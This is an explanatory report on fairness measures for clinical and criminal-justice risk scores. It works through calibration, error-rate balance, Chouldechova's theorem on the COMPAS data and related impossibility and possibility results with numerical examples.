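# Calibration Within Groups and Directional Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction

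## Calibration, error rates and three kinds of directional bias

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Doctors and hospitals use these scores to decide who should get a drug, a screening test, a home visit or a bed in intensive care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SCORE2, which estimates a European patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Researchers have recently begun to test language models that read a short description of a patient and assign a level of urgency.

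There are two common ways to check whether a clinical risk tool treats groups of patients alike. The first is to check calibration within groups, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group. For example, 20% of the women with a score of 20% fall ill, and so do 20% of the men with that score. The second is to look for directional bias, a systematic difference that runs against one group. A tool can be calibrated within groups and still have a directional bias, for several unrelated reasons. One reason is mathematical. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, certain measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. A score may also predict the wrong outcome, or a model may respond to the patient's gender or race, and her theorem covers neither of these problems.

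### From a score to a flag

In an invented example, a score for some illness gives each patient a value of 5%, 20% or 50%. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each.

| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: fall ill | Group B: patients | Group B: fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 400 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 245 |

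A group's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its members who have the outcome. Here it is 14% in A and 24.5% in B. The score is perfectly calibrated within groups because, in both groups, the share of people who fall ill at each score equals that score.

To act on a score, a clinic usually sets a decision threshold and flags or treats patients who score at or above it. The best threshold depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed cases. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*, a decision-maker who considers false alarms much worse should set the threshold higher. Suppose the clinic in the example flags everyone with a score of 20% or more. Each patient then falls into one of four cells, according to whether the clinic flagged them and whether they fell ill.

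| | Group A: flagged | Group A: not flagged | Group B: flagged | Group B: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall ill | 110 true positives | 30 false negatives | 230 true positives | 15 false negatives |
| Stay well | 290 false positives | 570 true negatives | 470 false positives | 285 true negatives |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in what goes into the denominator:

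- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the clinic misses. It is 30 out of 140 in A, or 21.4%, and 15 out of 245 in B, or 6.1%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the clinic flags. It is 290 out of 860 in A, or 33.7%, and 470 out of 755 in B, or 62.3%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 110 out of 400 in A, or 27.5%, and 230 out of 700 in B, or 32.9%.

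A score has error rate balance, which much of the literature calls equalized odds, when its FPR and FNR are both equal across groups. It has predictive parity when its PPV at a given threshold is equal across groups. This score is perfectly calibrated but has neither property.

The error rates differ because group B has more patients at scores of 20% and 50%, not because the scores are wrong. At a score of 20%, four in five patients in either group stay well, and each of them is a false positive if the clinic flags at 20%. The PPV is the average risk of the flagged patients, and it differs because three quarters of A's flagged patients score 20%, compared with four sevenths of B's. Chouldechova makes the general point that well-calibrated scores can fail predictive parity because the groups may be distributed differently across the scores.

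With the threshold moved to 50%, only one score value meets it, so the PPV is 50% in both groups and predictive parity now holds. The error rates still differ, with an FNR of 64.3% in A and 38.8% in B, and an FPR of 5.8% in A and 19.9% in B. An audit that reports predictive parity or error rates therefore has to state the threshold it used.

### What calibration does and does not guarantee

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe calibration as a basic goal for any probability estimate, and add that it should hold in each group separately. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a patient who has the outcome, S for the score and G for the group, calibration within groups means that

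P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

A score can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose that, among the 700 patients with a score of 20%, 10% of the 300 in A and 27.5% of the 400 in B fell ill. That gives 30 cases in A and 110 in B, or 20% of all 700 patients. The score would look perfectly calibrated in the pooled data while overstating the risk in A and understating it in B. Opposite errors like these occur in practice. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, was more likely to underestimate risk in Black people and to overestimate it in White people.

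A weaker condition, sufficiency, requires only that the outcome rate at each score be the same in every group, whether or not it equals the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s.

Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, but a score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. The invented score would do so if it printed "low", "medium" and "high" instead of percentages, or if it halved every percentage. *Classification* shows that such a score can be calibrated within groups by replacing each value with the outcome rate observed at that value, which is the same in every group. The difference is small in theory but matters in practice. A doctor who applied a fixed 20% threshold to the halved score would select only patients whose true risk was at least 40%.

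Terminology varies across the original papers, a problem Chakradeo and colleagues also complain of. Chouldechova's "calibration" is sufficiency in this report's terms.

An ordinary model trained to predict an outcome will also often satisfy sufficiency with no special effort, according to *Classification*, provided that it can infer each person's group from its data. A score of 20% describes the people who received it as a group, and their individual risks may differ. Even a very crude score could satisfy sufficiency. If the clinic gave everyone in A a score of 14% and everyone in B a score of 24.5%, the scores could be perfectly calibrated within groups, yet a 20% threshold would flag all of B and none of A.

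### Who is harmed depends on what a flag brings

The clinic makes mistakes in both groups, one kind more often in A and the other more often in B. Which group is worse off depends on what happens to flagged patients, which we have not yet specified.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) call a medical prediction "positively polar" when patients have an interest in ranking high, as with donor organs, places in intensive care or disease management programmes that cannot take everyone. They call it "negatively polar" when a high score leads to something coercive or punitive, such as involuntary commitment, quarantine or screening for child abuse.

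If a flag in the example leads to compulsory quarantine, the harm falls on B, where 62.3% of the people who would have stayed well are quarantined unnecessarily, compared with 33.7% in A. If the flag instead leads to a preventive treatment in short supply, the harm falls on A, where 21.4% of those who go on to fall ill never get it, compared with 6.1% in B. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases. The clinic flags people in B more often, both among those who fall ill and among those who stay well, so B gets more of the benefits or harms a flag brings.

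Most clinical flags are meant to get patients help. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, discuss three, including readmission scores and sepsis alarms. Patients with a high readmission score get home nursing, an early appointment and help with medication, so a false negative sends a high-risk patient home without support, while a false positive mostly uses up staff time. A sepsis alarm leads to blood cultures and antibiotics. They cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour of delay in effective antimicrobial treatment is associated with an average fall in survival of about 7.6%. They would compare groups on missed cases in both settings, but for sepsis only at a fixed alarm rate. That condition seems right, since a hospital can always miss fewer cases by sounding more alarms, up to the point where staff start ignoring them.

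In their remaining case, a high score for death in hospital can either help or harm the patient. It can bring closer monitoring or an earlier move to intensive care, but it can also bring a premature conversation about limiting treatment for a patient who was going to survive. An auditor therefore has to look at both error rates. Paulus and Kent think this sort of fairness question does not arise in some decisions, such as whether to take a statin, because doctor and patient both want only an accurate estimate. They concede that the polarity of a prediction is not always obvious, and that one formula can be used in both kinds of decision. For example, doctors use estimates of kidney function both to dose drugs and to manage transplant lists.

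*Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), follows the same logic in its practical advice. It recommends comparing false positives if the intervention could hurt people or is very expensive, and false negatives if it mainly helps them. This advice is sound but incomplete, because *Aequitas* allows two ways to count false positives, as a share of the people who stay well (the FPR) or as a share of the people flagged (1 minus the PPV). In the example, group B is worse off by the FPR, but group A is worse off by the second measure, with 72.5% of its flags being false alarms, against 67.1% in B. False negatives raise the same difficulty. The FNR differs widely between the groups, but exactly 5% of unflagged patients fall ill in each. Anyone reading an audit should therefore check which denominator it uses.

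The choice of measure also depends on the hospital's situation. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* gives two examples. In a department where some ethnic groups wait much longer for a bed, calibration across groups helps prevent the score from wrongly moving them up or down the queue. If the concern is that patients are being sent home when they should have been admitted, the relevant measure is the FNR in each group.

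### Error-rate gap, label bias and swap asymmetry

"Directional bias" can refer to at least three different things in a clinical tool. Detecting each one requires different data, and a tool may have one without the others.

An error-rate gap is a signed difference between groups in false positive rate or false negative rate. A sepsis alarm that misses 21% of cases in one group of patients and 6% in another has an error-rate gap against the first group. To measure the gap, an auditor needs the scores, the threshold and the patients' outcomes. Chouldechova's theorem is about this kind of bias.

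Label bias is error caused by a recorded outcome that understates or overstates one group's real need. Paulus and Kent give the example of cancer screening. Affluent communities have inflated rates of diagnosed breast and thyroid cancer, so a model trained on diagnoses may direct even more screening to people who already get plenty.

Calibration does not protect against this, because the auditor checks the score against the same faulty record. Suppose that group B's records omit one real case in five at every score. The invented score still fits the records perfectly, but the true risks in B at its three values are now 6.25%, 25% and 62.5%. A patient in B with a score of 20% is therefore at higher risk than a patient in A with the same score. The dataset alone would not reveal this and, as Paulus and Kent point out, one needs outside knowledge of how the outcome was recorded.

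To test for swap asymmetry, an auditor gives the model counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of a patient description that differ only in one demographic detail, such as gender. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. The model shows swap asymmetry if these changes disadvantage one group more often than the other. For example, a triage model might rate the same chest pain as less urgent in the female version more often than in the male version.

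The flip rate and the asymmetry are separate quantities. If a model changes its answer in 120 pairs out of 1,000, the flip rate is 12%. If 80 of those flips give the woman the less urgent level and 40 give it to the man, the asymmetry ratio is 2.0. If there are 60 each way, the ratio is 1.0, and the model is just as unstable but favours neither sex. An auditor can calculate both figures without knowing what happened to any patient.

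The phrase "Chouldechova dissociation" comes from work on this last kind of bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited language models on emergency triage with pairs of this sort. They report the asymmetry as an F/M ratio, the number of flips against the female version divided by the number against the male version. They used the phrase for a model whose flips went against women more often than men, although its urgency levels corresponded to nearly the same hospital admission rates in both. Because urgency levels are not probabilities, the property Young and Matthews checked is sufficiency. They explicitly disclaim a one-to-one match with Chouldechova's theorem, which is about groups, not about what happens when one patient's gender changes. The theorem also depends on a difference in base rates, whereas a swap asymmetry can appear when base rates are equal.

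## COMPAS and Chouldechova's proof

Chouldechova's theorem came out of a dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score used in criminal courts that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, usually within a day of entering jail, and the software uses their answers and some official records to calculate a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now called Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida uses the score mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial.

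### ProPublica's finding and the replies

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted defendants as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years. It treated every score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

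| | Black: score 5–10 | Black: score 1–4 | White: score 5–10 | White: score 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants were flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR). Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had low scores (the false negative rate, or FNR). If a flag means detention, both differences work against Black defendants.

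Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's own table, 63.0% of flagged Black defendants and 59.1% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag was if anything slightly more reliable for Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes another of the company's complaints, that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants.

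In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a different defence, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which is that a given score should correspond to the same average outcome in every group. Because COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10 and not probabilities, this property is sufficiency, which Chouldechova calls calibration.

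Flores and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data on 5,278 defendants, predicting a new arrest from the COMPAS score, race, age and sex. Once the score was in the model, race made no statistically significant difference, and the relationship between score and arrest was about equally steep in both groups. The raw rearrest rates were also close. Among defendants labeled low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for those labeled medium risk, and 73% and 75% for those labeled high risk.

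The six-point difference among low-risk defendants is too large to be due to chance, given about 1,400 people in each group. Part of it probably arises because the low-risk label covers four score values. White defendants clustered at the lowest scores, while Black defendants were spread evenly across the range, so Black defendants with a low-risk label would tend to have the higher scores within it. COMPAS therefore seems to satisfy sufficiency approximately for race. It does worse for sex, since ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

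Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe developed the recidivism scale for people already under supervision, whereas ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. That is fair, but Broward County was using the score on those people. Another of their objections was that ProPublica treated a score meant to inform probabilities as a yes-or-no prediction. This seems weaker, because a judge has to release or detain each defendant, and error rates describe what happens when such decisions follow the score.

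### Deriving the identity

ProPublica and Northpointe had both counted correctly. ProPublica divided the errors by the number of people with or without a new arrest, and Northpointe divided them by the number of people with or without a flag. Chouldechova showed that a single equation relates the two sets of fractions through the base rate.

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. TP is the number of true positives and FP is the number of false positives.

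1. Everyone with the outcome gets a flag except the share FNR, so

   TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N.

2. Among people without the outcome, the share FPR gets a flag, so

   FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N.

3. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), and therefore 1 − PPV = FP / (TP + FP). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

   (1 − PPV) / PPV = FP / TP.

4. Substituting the expressions for FP and TP cancels N:

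   (1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FNR) × p].

5. Multiplying both sides by (1 − FNR) × p / (1 − p) leaves FPR alone on one side:

   **FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).**

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. The second is the number of false alarms per correct flag, and the third is the share of people with the outcome who get a flag. For Black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 0.448. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 0.235. These products are the false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

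The derivation uses only the definitions of the four rates, so it does not depend on how the designers built the score, which variables they used or whether they were prejudiced. It would also hold for a doctor who sorted patients into high and low risk by intuition.

### Why the three rates cannot all match

Suppose that a flag has the same PPV in groups A and B, and the same FNR. The second and third factors are then equal in the two groups, so dividing one group's equation by the other's leaves only the base rates:

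FPR in A / FPR in B = [p_A / (1 − p_A)] / [p_B / (1 − p_B)].

The odds p / (1 − p) rise with p, so if the base rates differ, the right-hand side cannot equal 1, and the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR. Similarly, if PPV and FPR are equal across groups, the FNR must differ. A flag with predictive parity therefore cannot have error rate balance when the base rates are unequal.

There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and all three rates can match. They can also match if there are no false positives, as in perfect prediction. PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and the FNR can be equal too. The identity divides by PPV, so it does not apply to a flag that is never right. A flag that is always right or never right is unlikely in a court or a hospital.

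Chouldechova's proof relies on equal PPV at a threshold, which is not the same as calibration. In a shorter version of the paper from October 2016, Chouldechova wrote that a calibrated score must have equal PPV across groups. That is true of a score with only two values but not in general, as the invented clinic score showed. Chouldechova corrected this in the February 2017 version and based the theorem on predictive parity instead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a separate result for calibrated scores that does not involve a threshold.

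Chouldechova calls the differences ProPublica found a "direct consequence" of applying an instrument with predictive parity to groups with different base rates. The theorem implies that some imbalance was unavoidable, but it does not fix the size of the gap. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the white rate, the ratio of the two groups' base-rate odds. The actual ratio was 1.91. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants lowered the ratio, but their much lower FNR raised it by more.

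### What the Broward County data show

Chouldechova worked with the 6,150 defendants recorded in ProPublica's tables as Black (3,696) or white (2,454). The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Her main comparisons use a cutoff of 4, meaning that defendants scoring above 4 count as high risk. At that cutoff, the PPV for white defendants was 0.591. She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated in her sense and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but lacked error rate balance across the range of cutoffs.

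Some critics of ProPublica preferred a cutoff of 7, with only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk. Flores and colleagues recalculated the rates at this cutoff. The FPR fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the FNR rose to 62% and 80%. The difference in FPR is smaller in percentage points than at the lower cutoff but larger as a ratio, since Black defendants with no new arrest were now nearly three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. Chouldechova also argues against the higher cutoff because it misses most recidivists, and in estimates from the field a missed recidivist counts between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

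Differences in criminal record and charge severity did not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova ran logistic regressions on the defendants who had no new arrest. With race alone in the model, the odds of a false high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. (This is a ratio of odds, so it is larger than the 1.91 ratio of the rates.) After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, the odds ratio fell to 1.72. Differences in FPR also remained among defendants with few prior offences, including those facing only a misdemeanour charge.

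Criminal history, age and the other variables account for only part of the gap. The remainder is not evidence that COMPAS responds to race itself, because the adjustment covers four characteristics and the questionnaire has more than 130 questions. Only a test for swap asymmetry could show whether race alone changes the score.

The data also contain a mistake that no party to the dispute noticed. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two years of follow-up. Barenstein found that the journalists had dropped these defendants if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. ProPublica's two-year dataset, which covers 7,214 defendants of all races, therefore contains 998 recidivists who should not be in it. Without them, the base rate for Black defendants is 43% and their PPV falls from 0.63 to 0.55, while the base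 rate for white defendants is 30% and their PPV falls from 0.59 to 0.49.

Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates. The FPR depends only on people with no new arrest, and none of the extra defendants were in that group. The FNR barely moves because the extra recidivists had scores much like those of the other recidivists. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, but Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker because the difference in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six. Because PPV depends heavily on the proportion of recidivists in the sample, the uncorrected figures of 63% and 59% overstate the reliability of a COMPAS flag.

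### From error rates to average penalties

To connect error rates to harm, Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule. A low-risk defendant gets the minimum penalty, t_min, and a high-risk defendant gets the maximum, t_max. For people in a given group with a given outcome, let h be the share with a high-risk label. Their average penalty is

t_max × h + t_min × (1 − h) = t_min + (t_max − t_min) × h.

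When two groups face the same penalties, t_min cancels, and the difference in their average penalties is (t_max − t_min) times the difference in h. Two corollaries follow. Among people who do not reoffend, h is the FPR, so Black defendants' average penalty exceeds that of white defendants by

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white).

Among people who do reoffend, h is 1 − FNR, so the difference is

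(t_max − t_min) × (FNR_white − FNR_Black).

Suppose the minimum is no jail time and the maximum is 12 months. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Among those who do reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average. The rule does not use race, and it gives everyone with the same label the same sentence.

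Equation 3.1 in the February 2017 preprint reverses the penalties, assigning t_min to scores above the cutoff and t_max to scores below it. Both corollaries are correct, but the equation, taken literally, would reverse their signs. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes stricter penalties for high-risk defendants, the proof in the appendix multiplies t_max by the probability of a high-risk label, and the October 2016 version assigns the two penalties correctly.

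Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. She applied both the all-or-nothing rule and a gradual one, in which the penalty rises in equal steps from the minimum at a score of 1 to the maximum at a score of 10. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, among recidivists and non-recidivists alike, except in the most serious charge category, where the numbers were small and the results not significant. The difference therefore persists under the gradual rule, which removes the cutoff that Flores and colleagues objected to. The sentences are hypothetical, and she gave every defendant the same prior record score, a main input to the Pennsylvania ranges, because the data did not allow her to work out each person's score.

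The algebra is the same whether a flag brings help or a penalty. Chouldechova notes that some criminal justice scores are used to provide help, including one that federal courts use to direct efforts at reducing reoffending. She therefore limits her analysis to penalties.

### Three ways to adjust a classifier

A score's designer cannot choose the base rates but has some control over the other three quantities. Chouldechova lists three options, each of which equalises two of these quantities and lets the third differ. The identity gives the resulting figures for Broward County if white defendants' rates stay the same and Black defendants' rates change to match them.

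| | PPV, Black defendants | FPR, Black defendants | FNR, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 63.0% | 44.8% | 28.0% |
| Equal PPV and FPR | 59.1% | 23.5% | 68.0% |
| Equal PPV and FNR | 59.1% | 38.3% | 47.7% |
| Equal FPR and FNR | 70.2% | 23.5% | 47.7% |

Equalising PPV and FPR has the most obvious drawback. Chouldechova puts the resulting FNR for Black defendants at around 0.7 and calls this a substantial drop in accuracy. Of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, about 1,290 would have been labelled low-risk, compared with the 532 who actually were. In the 12-month example, the racial difference in average penalties among non-recidivists would disappear, but white recidivists would now serve about 2.4 months more on average than Black recidivists.

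She also worries that equalising PPV and FNR may increase the disparity among non-recidivists while reducing it among recidivists. With these numbers, however, the difference would vanish among recidivists and shrink from 2.6 months to 1.8 among non-recidivists. But far more Black recidivists would go unflagged than at present.

Chouldechova suggests that the best option, at least in some cases, may be to give up equal PPV and balance both error rates. She shows that even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. Fully matching the white error rates would require a PPV of 70.2% for Black defendants, 11 percentage points above the white figure. The observed difference is only about four points, so COMPAS's error rates must still differ between the groups even though its predictive parity is approximate.

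One way to balance the error rates is to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants. At some scores, a white defendant would then be flagged and a Black defendant would not, despite having roughly the same chance of a new arrest. People who regard sufficiency as the test of fairness would object to this. Equal overall rates can also hide unequal rates among defendants with similar criminal records, as Chouldechova warned in 2016, so whoever adjusts the score has to decide how finely to divide the population.

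The table is also limited because the identity determines only which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, not which of them a particular score can reach. Moving the cutoff changes both FPR and FNR, and some combinations may require a more accurate score.

### A new arrest is not a new offence

All of these figures count arrests, whereas the courts want to know who will commit another crime. Chouldechova treats this as a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, comparisons of error rates may be misleading.

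Suppose, for example, that 60% of defendants in each group actually reoffended, but police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and only 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, as in the Broward data. The theorem would rule out equal PPV, FPR and FNR across the groups if the outcome were recorded arrests, but not if it were actual reoffending, because those base rates would be equal.

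Flores and colleagues acknowledge that racial differences in rearrest rates reflect both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system, which they allow may be biased. Their test compares scores with arrests, so it would give the same reassuring result whichever of the two explained the difference. If bias in the system explained it, the arrest data would have label bias, which also occurs in medicine when a record such as spending stands in for illness.

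## When calibrated scores can and cannot have equal error rates

A score can be calibrated within groups and still have equal false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) at a common threshold, even when the base rates are far apart. A common but incorrect summary of Chouldechova's theorem, and of a related one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, is that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) put it almost exactly this way in the introduction to *The Pokémon Theorem*, although the version they prove is more careful.

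Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call the summary a misconception that arises because people apply calibration to the score but the error-rate condition to the flag. The impossibility theorems apply both conditions to the same output.

| First condition | Second condition | If base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| The score is calibrated within groups | The score has equal averages among people with the outcome, and among people without it | Only with perfect prediction |
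| The flag has equal positive predictive value (PPV) | The flag has equal FPR and FNR | Only if the flag is always right or never right |
| The score is calibrated within groups | The flag has equal FPR and FNR | Sometimes possible |

Chouldechova's theorem is the second row. The first row is the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and the loose summary denies the third.

### The theorem about scores

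*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* sets out three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not have it. Its theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

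The proof starts with a group of N people with base rate p. Let y be the average score of those with the outcome and x the average score of those without it.

1. By calibration, a fraction s of the people with score s have the outcome, so the number of them with the outcome equals the sum of their scores. Adding up over all values of s, the scores in the whole group sum to the number of people with the outcome, pN.

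2. The same sum is also pN × y from the people with the outcome plus (1 − p)N × x from everyone else. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by N gives

   p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

3. Rearranging,

   **x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).**

4. If x and y are the same in two groups but p is not, the equation can hold in both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the outcome then has a score of 0, and everyone with it has a score of 1.

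As in Chouldechova's identity, the relationship between the two kinds of error depends on the odds of the outcome, but here the errors are average scores and the PPV does not appear.

Equal base rates make balance possible but do not guarantee it. Suppose half the members of each of two groups fall ill, and a score predicts perfectly in one group but assigns everyone in the other a risk of 50%. The score is calibrated in both groups, but the average predicted risk for healthy people is 0% in the first and 50% in the second.

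Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Allowing small violations of the conditions therefore does little to avoid the conflict between them.

### Equalising one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of the balance requirement a calibrated score could satisfy. They call x the generalised FPR and 1 − y the generalised FNR, because these equal the ordinary error rates when every score is 0 or 1.

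For a calibrated score, the equation in step 3 fixes the ratio between the generalised FPR and the generalised FNR, so the two rise and fall together. With ordinary error rates, moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. When the two generalised rates are plotted against each other, all the calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line through the origin. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. Unless prediction is perfect, a designer can therefore match the generalised FPR, the generalised FNR or one weighted sum of the two across groups, but not two of these at once.

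Pleiss and colleagues assume that the designer has already done as well as the data allow in both groups. Equalising even one error rate then requires making the score worse for the group with the lower rate. Their method picks some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people picked at random have the outcome at the base rate. They prove that no other calibrated score achieves the same equality with fewer errors.

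The clinic score from the first example, with values of 5%, 20% and 50%, has a generalised FNR of 72.5% in group A and 62.6% in group B. To raise B's rate to A's level, the clinic would have to give about 77% of B's patients the group's base rate of 24.5% as their score, whatever their real results. About 230 of the 300 patients in B with a 50% risk would lose that score, and nobody in A would benefit. The clinic could not match the generalised FPR, which is 20.3% in B and 11.8% in A, because even if everyone in A got the base rate, A's figure would rise only to 14%.

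Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it makes one group strictly worse off and chooses at random which members bear the loss. Both objections are strong in medicine, where a hospital using the method would hide a known risk from doctors, and a patient could miss treatment as a result.

They tested the method on real data, including records of 906 adults with and without heart disease. They compared middle-aged and older people, counting a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted error totals were already nearly equal, so the method changed little, though the mix of errors still differed between the age groups. With COMPAS, they found it impossible to match the generalised FPR of Black and white defendants, for the same reason as in the clinic. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most settings, and for COMPAS they recommend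 using more data or better variables to improve the predictions for Black defendants.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates

These results all concern average scores. A clinic that uses a threshold also cares about the resulting error rates, which can be equal across groups.

In a new example, a blood test is positive in 80% of patients who have a disease and negative in 80% of those who do not. Both rates are the same in groups A and B, but the disease is more common in B. Each group has 1,000 patients.

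| | A: positive | A: negative | B: positive | B: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 160 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 160 | 640 | 100 | 400 |
| All | 320 | 680 | 500 | 500 |
| Share with the disease | 50% | 5.9% | 80% | 20% |

The clinic uses the last row as its risk score. A patient in A gets 50% after a positive test and 5.9% after a negative one, while a patient in B gets 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. The score is calibrated within groups by construction. The clinic flags everyone with a score of 40% or more, that is, everyone who tests positive. The FPR is 160 out of 800 in A and 100 out of 500 in B, or 20% in both. The FNR is 40 out of 200 in A and 100 out of 500 in B, also 20% in both.

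Bayes' theorem gives this score for any test that works equally well in two groups with different base rates.

The example is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem because the PPV differs between the groups, at 50% in A and 80% in B. The three factors in her identity multiply to 0.2 in both groups (0.25 × 1 × 0.8 in A and 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 in B) because the difference in PPV exactly offsets the difference in base rates.

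It is also consistent with the theorem about scores, because both balance conditions fail. Patients with the disease have an average score of 41.2% in A and 68.0% in B, and patients without it average 14.7% and 32.0%. The flag does not reflect these differences, because scores of 50% and 80% lead to the same decision.

The error rates match at any threshold above 20% and up to 50%. They also match at thresholds of 5.9% or less, where the clinic flags everyone in both groups, and above 80%, where it flags nobody. They differ at all other thresholds. At 15%, for example, the clinic would flag everyone in B but only the people who tested positive in A, and at 60% it would flag the people who tested positive in B but nobody in A. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, a score that satisfies sufficiency and has equal error rates at every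 threshold must perfectly separate people with and without the outcome, which this score does not do.

The clinic could get equal error rates at every threshold by leaving the group out of the score. Everyone with a positive test would then get a score of 68.3%, and everyone with a negative test 11.9%. But the score would no longer be calibrated within groups. It would overstate the risk of patients in A and understate that of patients in B, whatever their test result.

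### When both are attainable

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, give general conditions under which a calibrated score can produce equal error rates. They prove that no single output, whether a score or a flag, can be calibrated and have equal error rates if the base rates differ and the outcome remains uncertain. They then require only the score to be calibrated and only the flag to have equal error rates.

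They start with a test for whether a given flag could have come from a calibrated score with threshold t. It could if, in every group, the PPV is at least t and the outcome rate among unflagged people is below t. Both conditions are necessary because, for a calibrated score, the PPV is the average of the scores at or above the threshold, and the outcome rate among unflagged people is the average of the scores below it. The conditions are also sufficient because, as in the blood test example, we can always build a calibrated score by giving flagged people their group's PPV and unflagged people the outcome rate among unflagged people in their group. In that example, the lowest PPV was 50% and the highest outcome rate among unflagged patients was 20%, so thresholds between those two figures worked.

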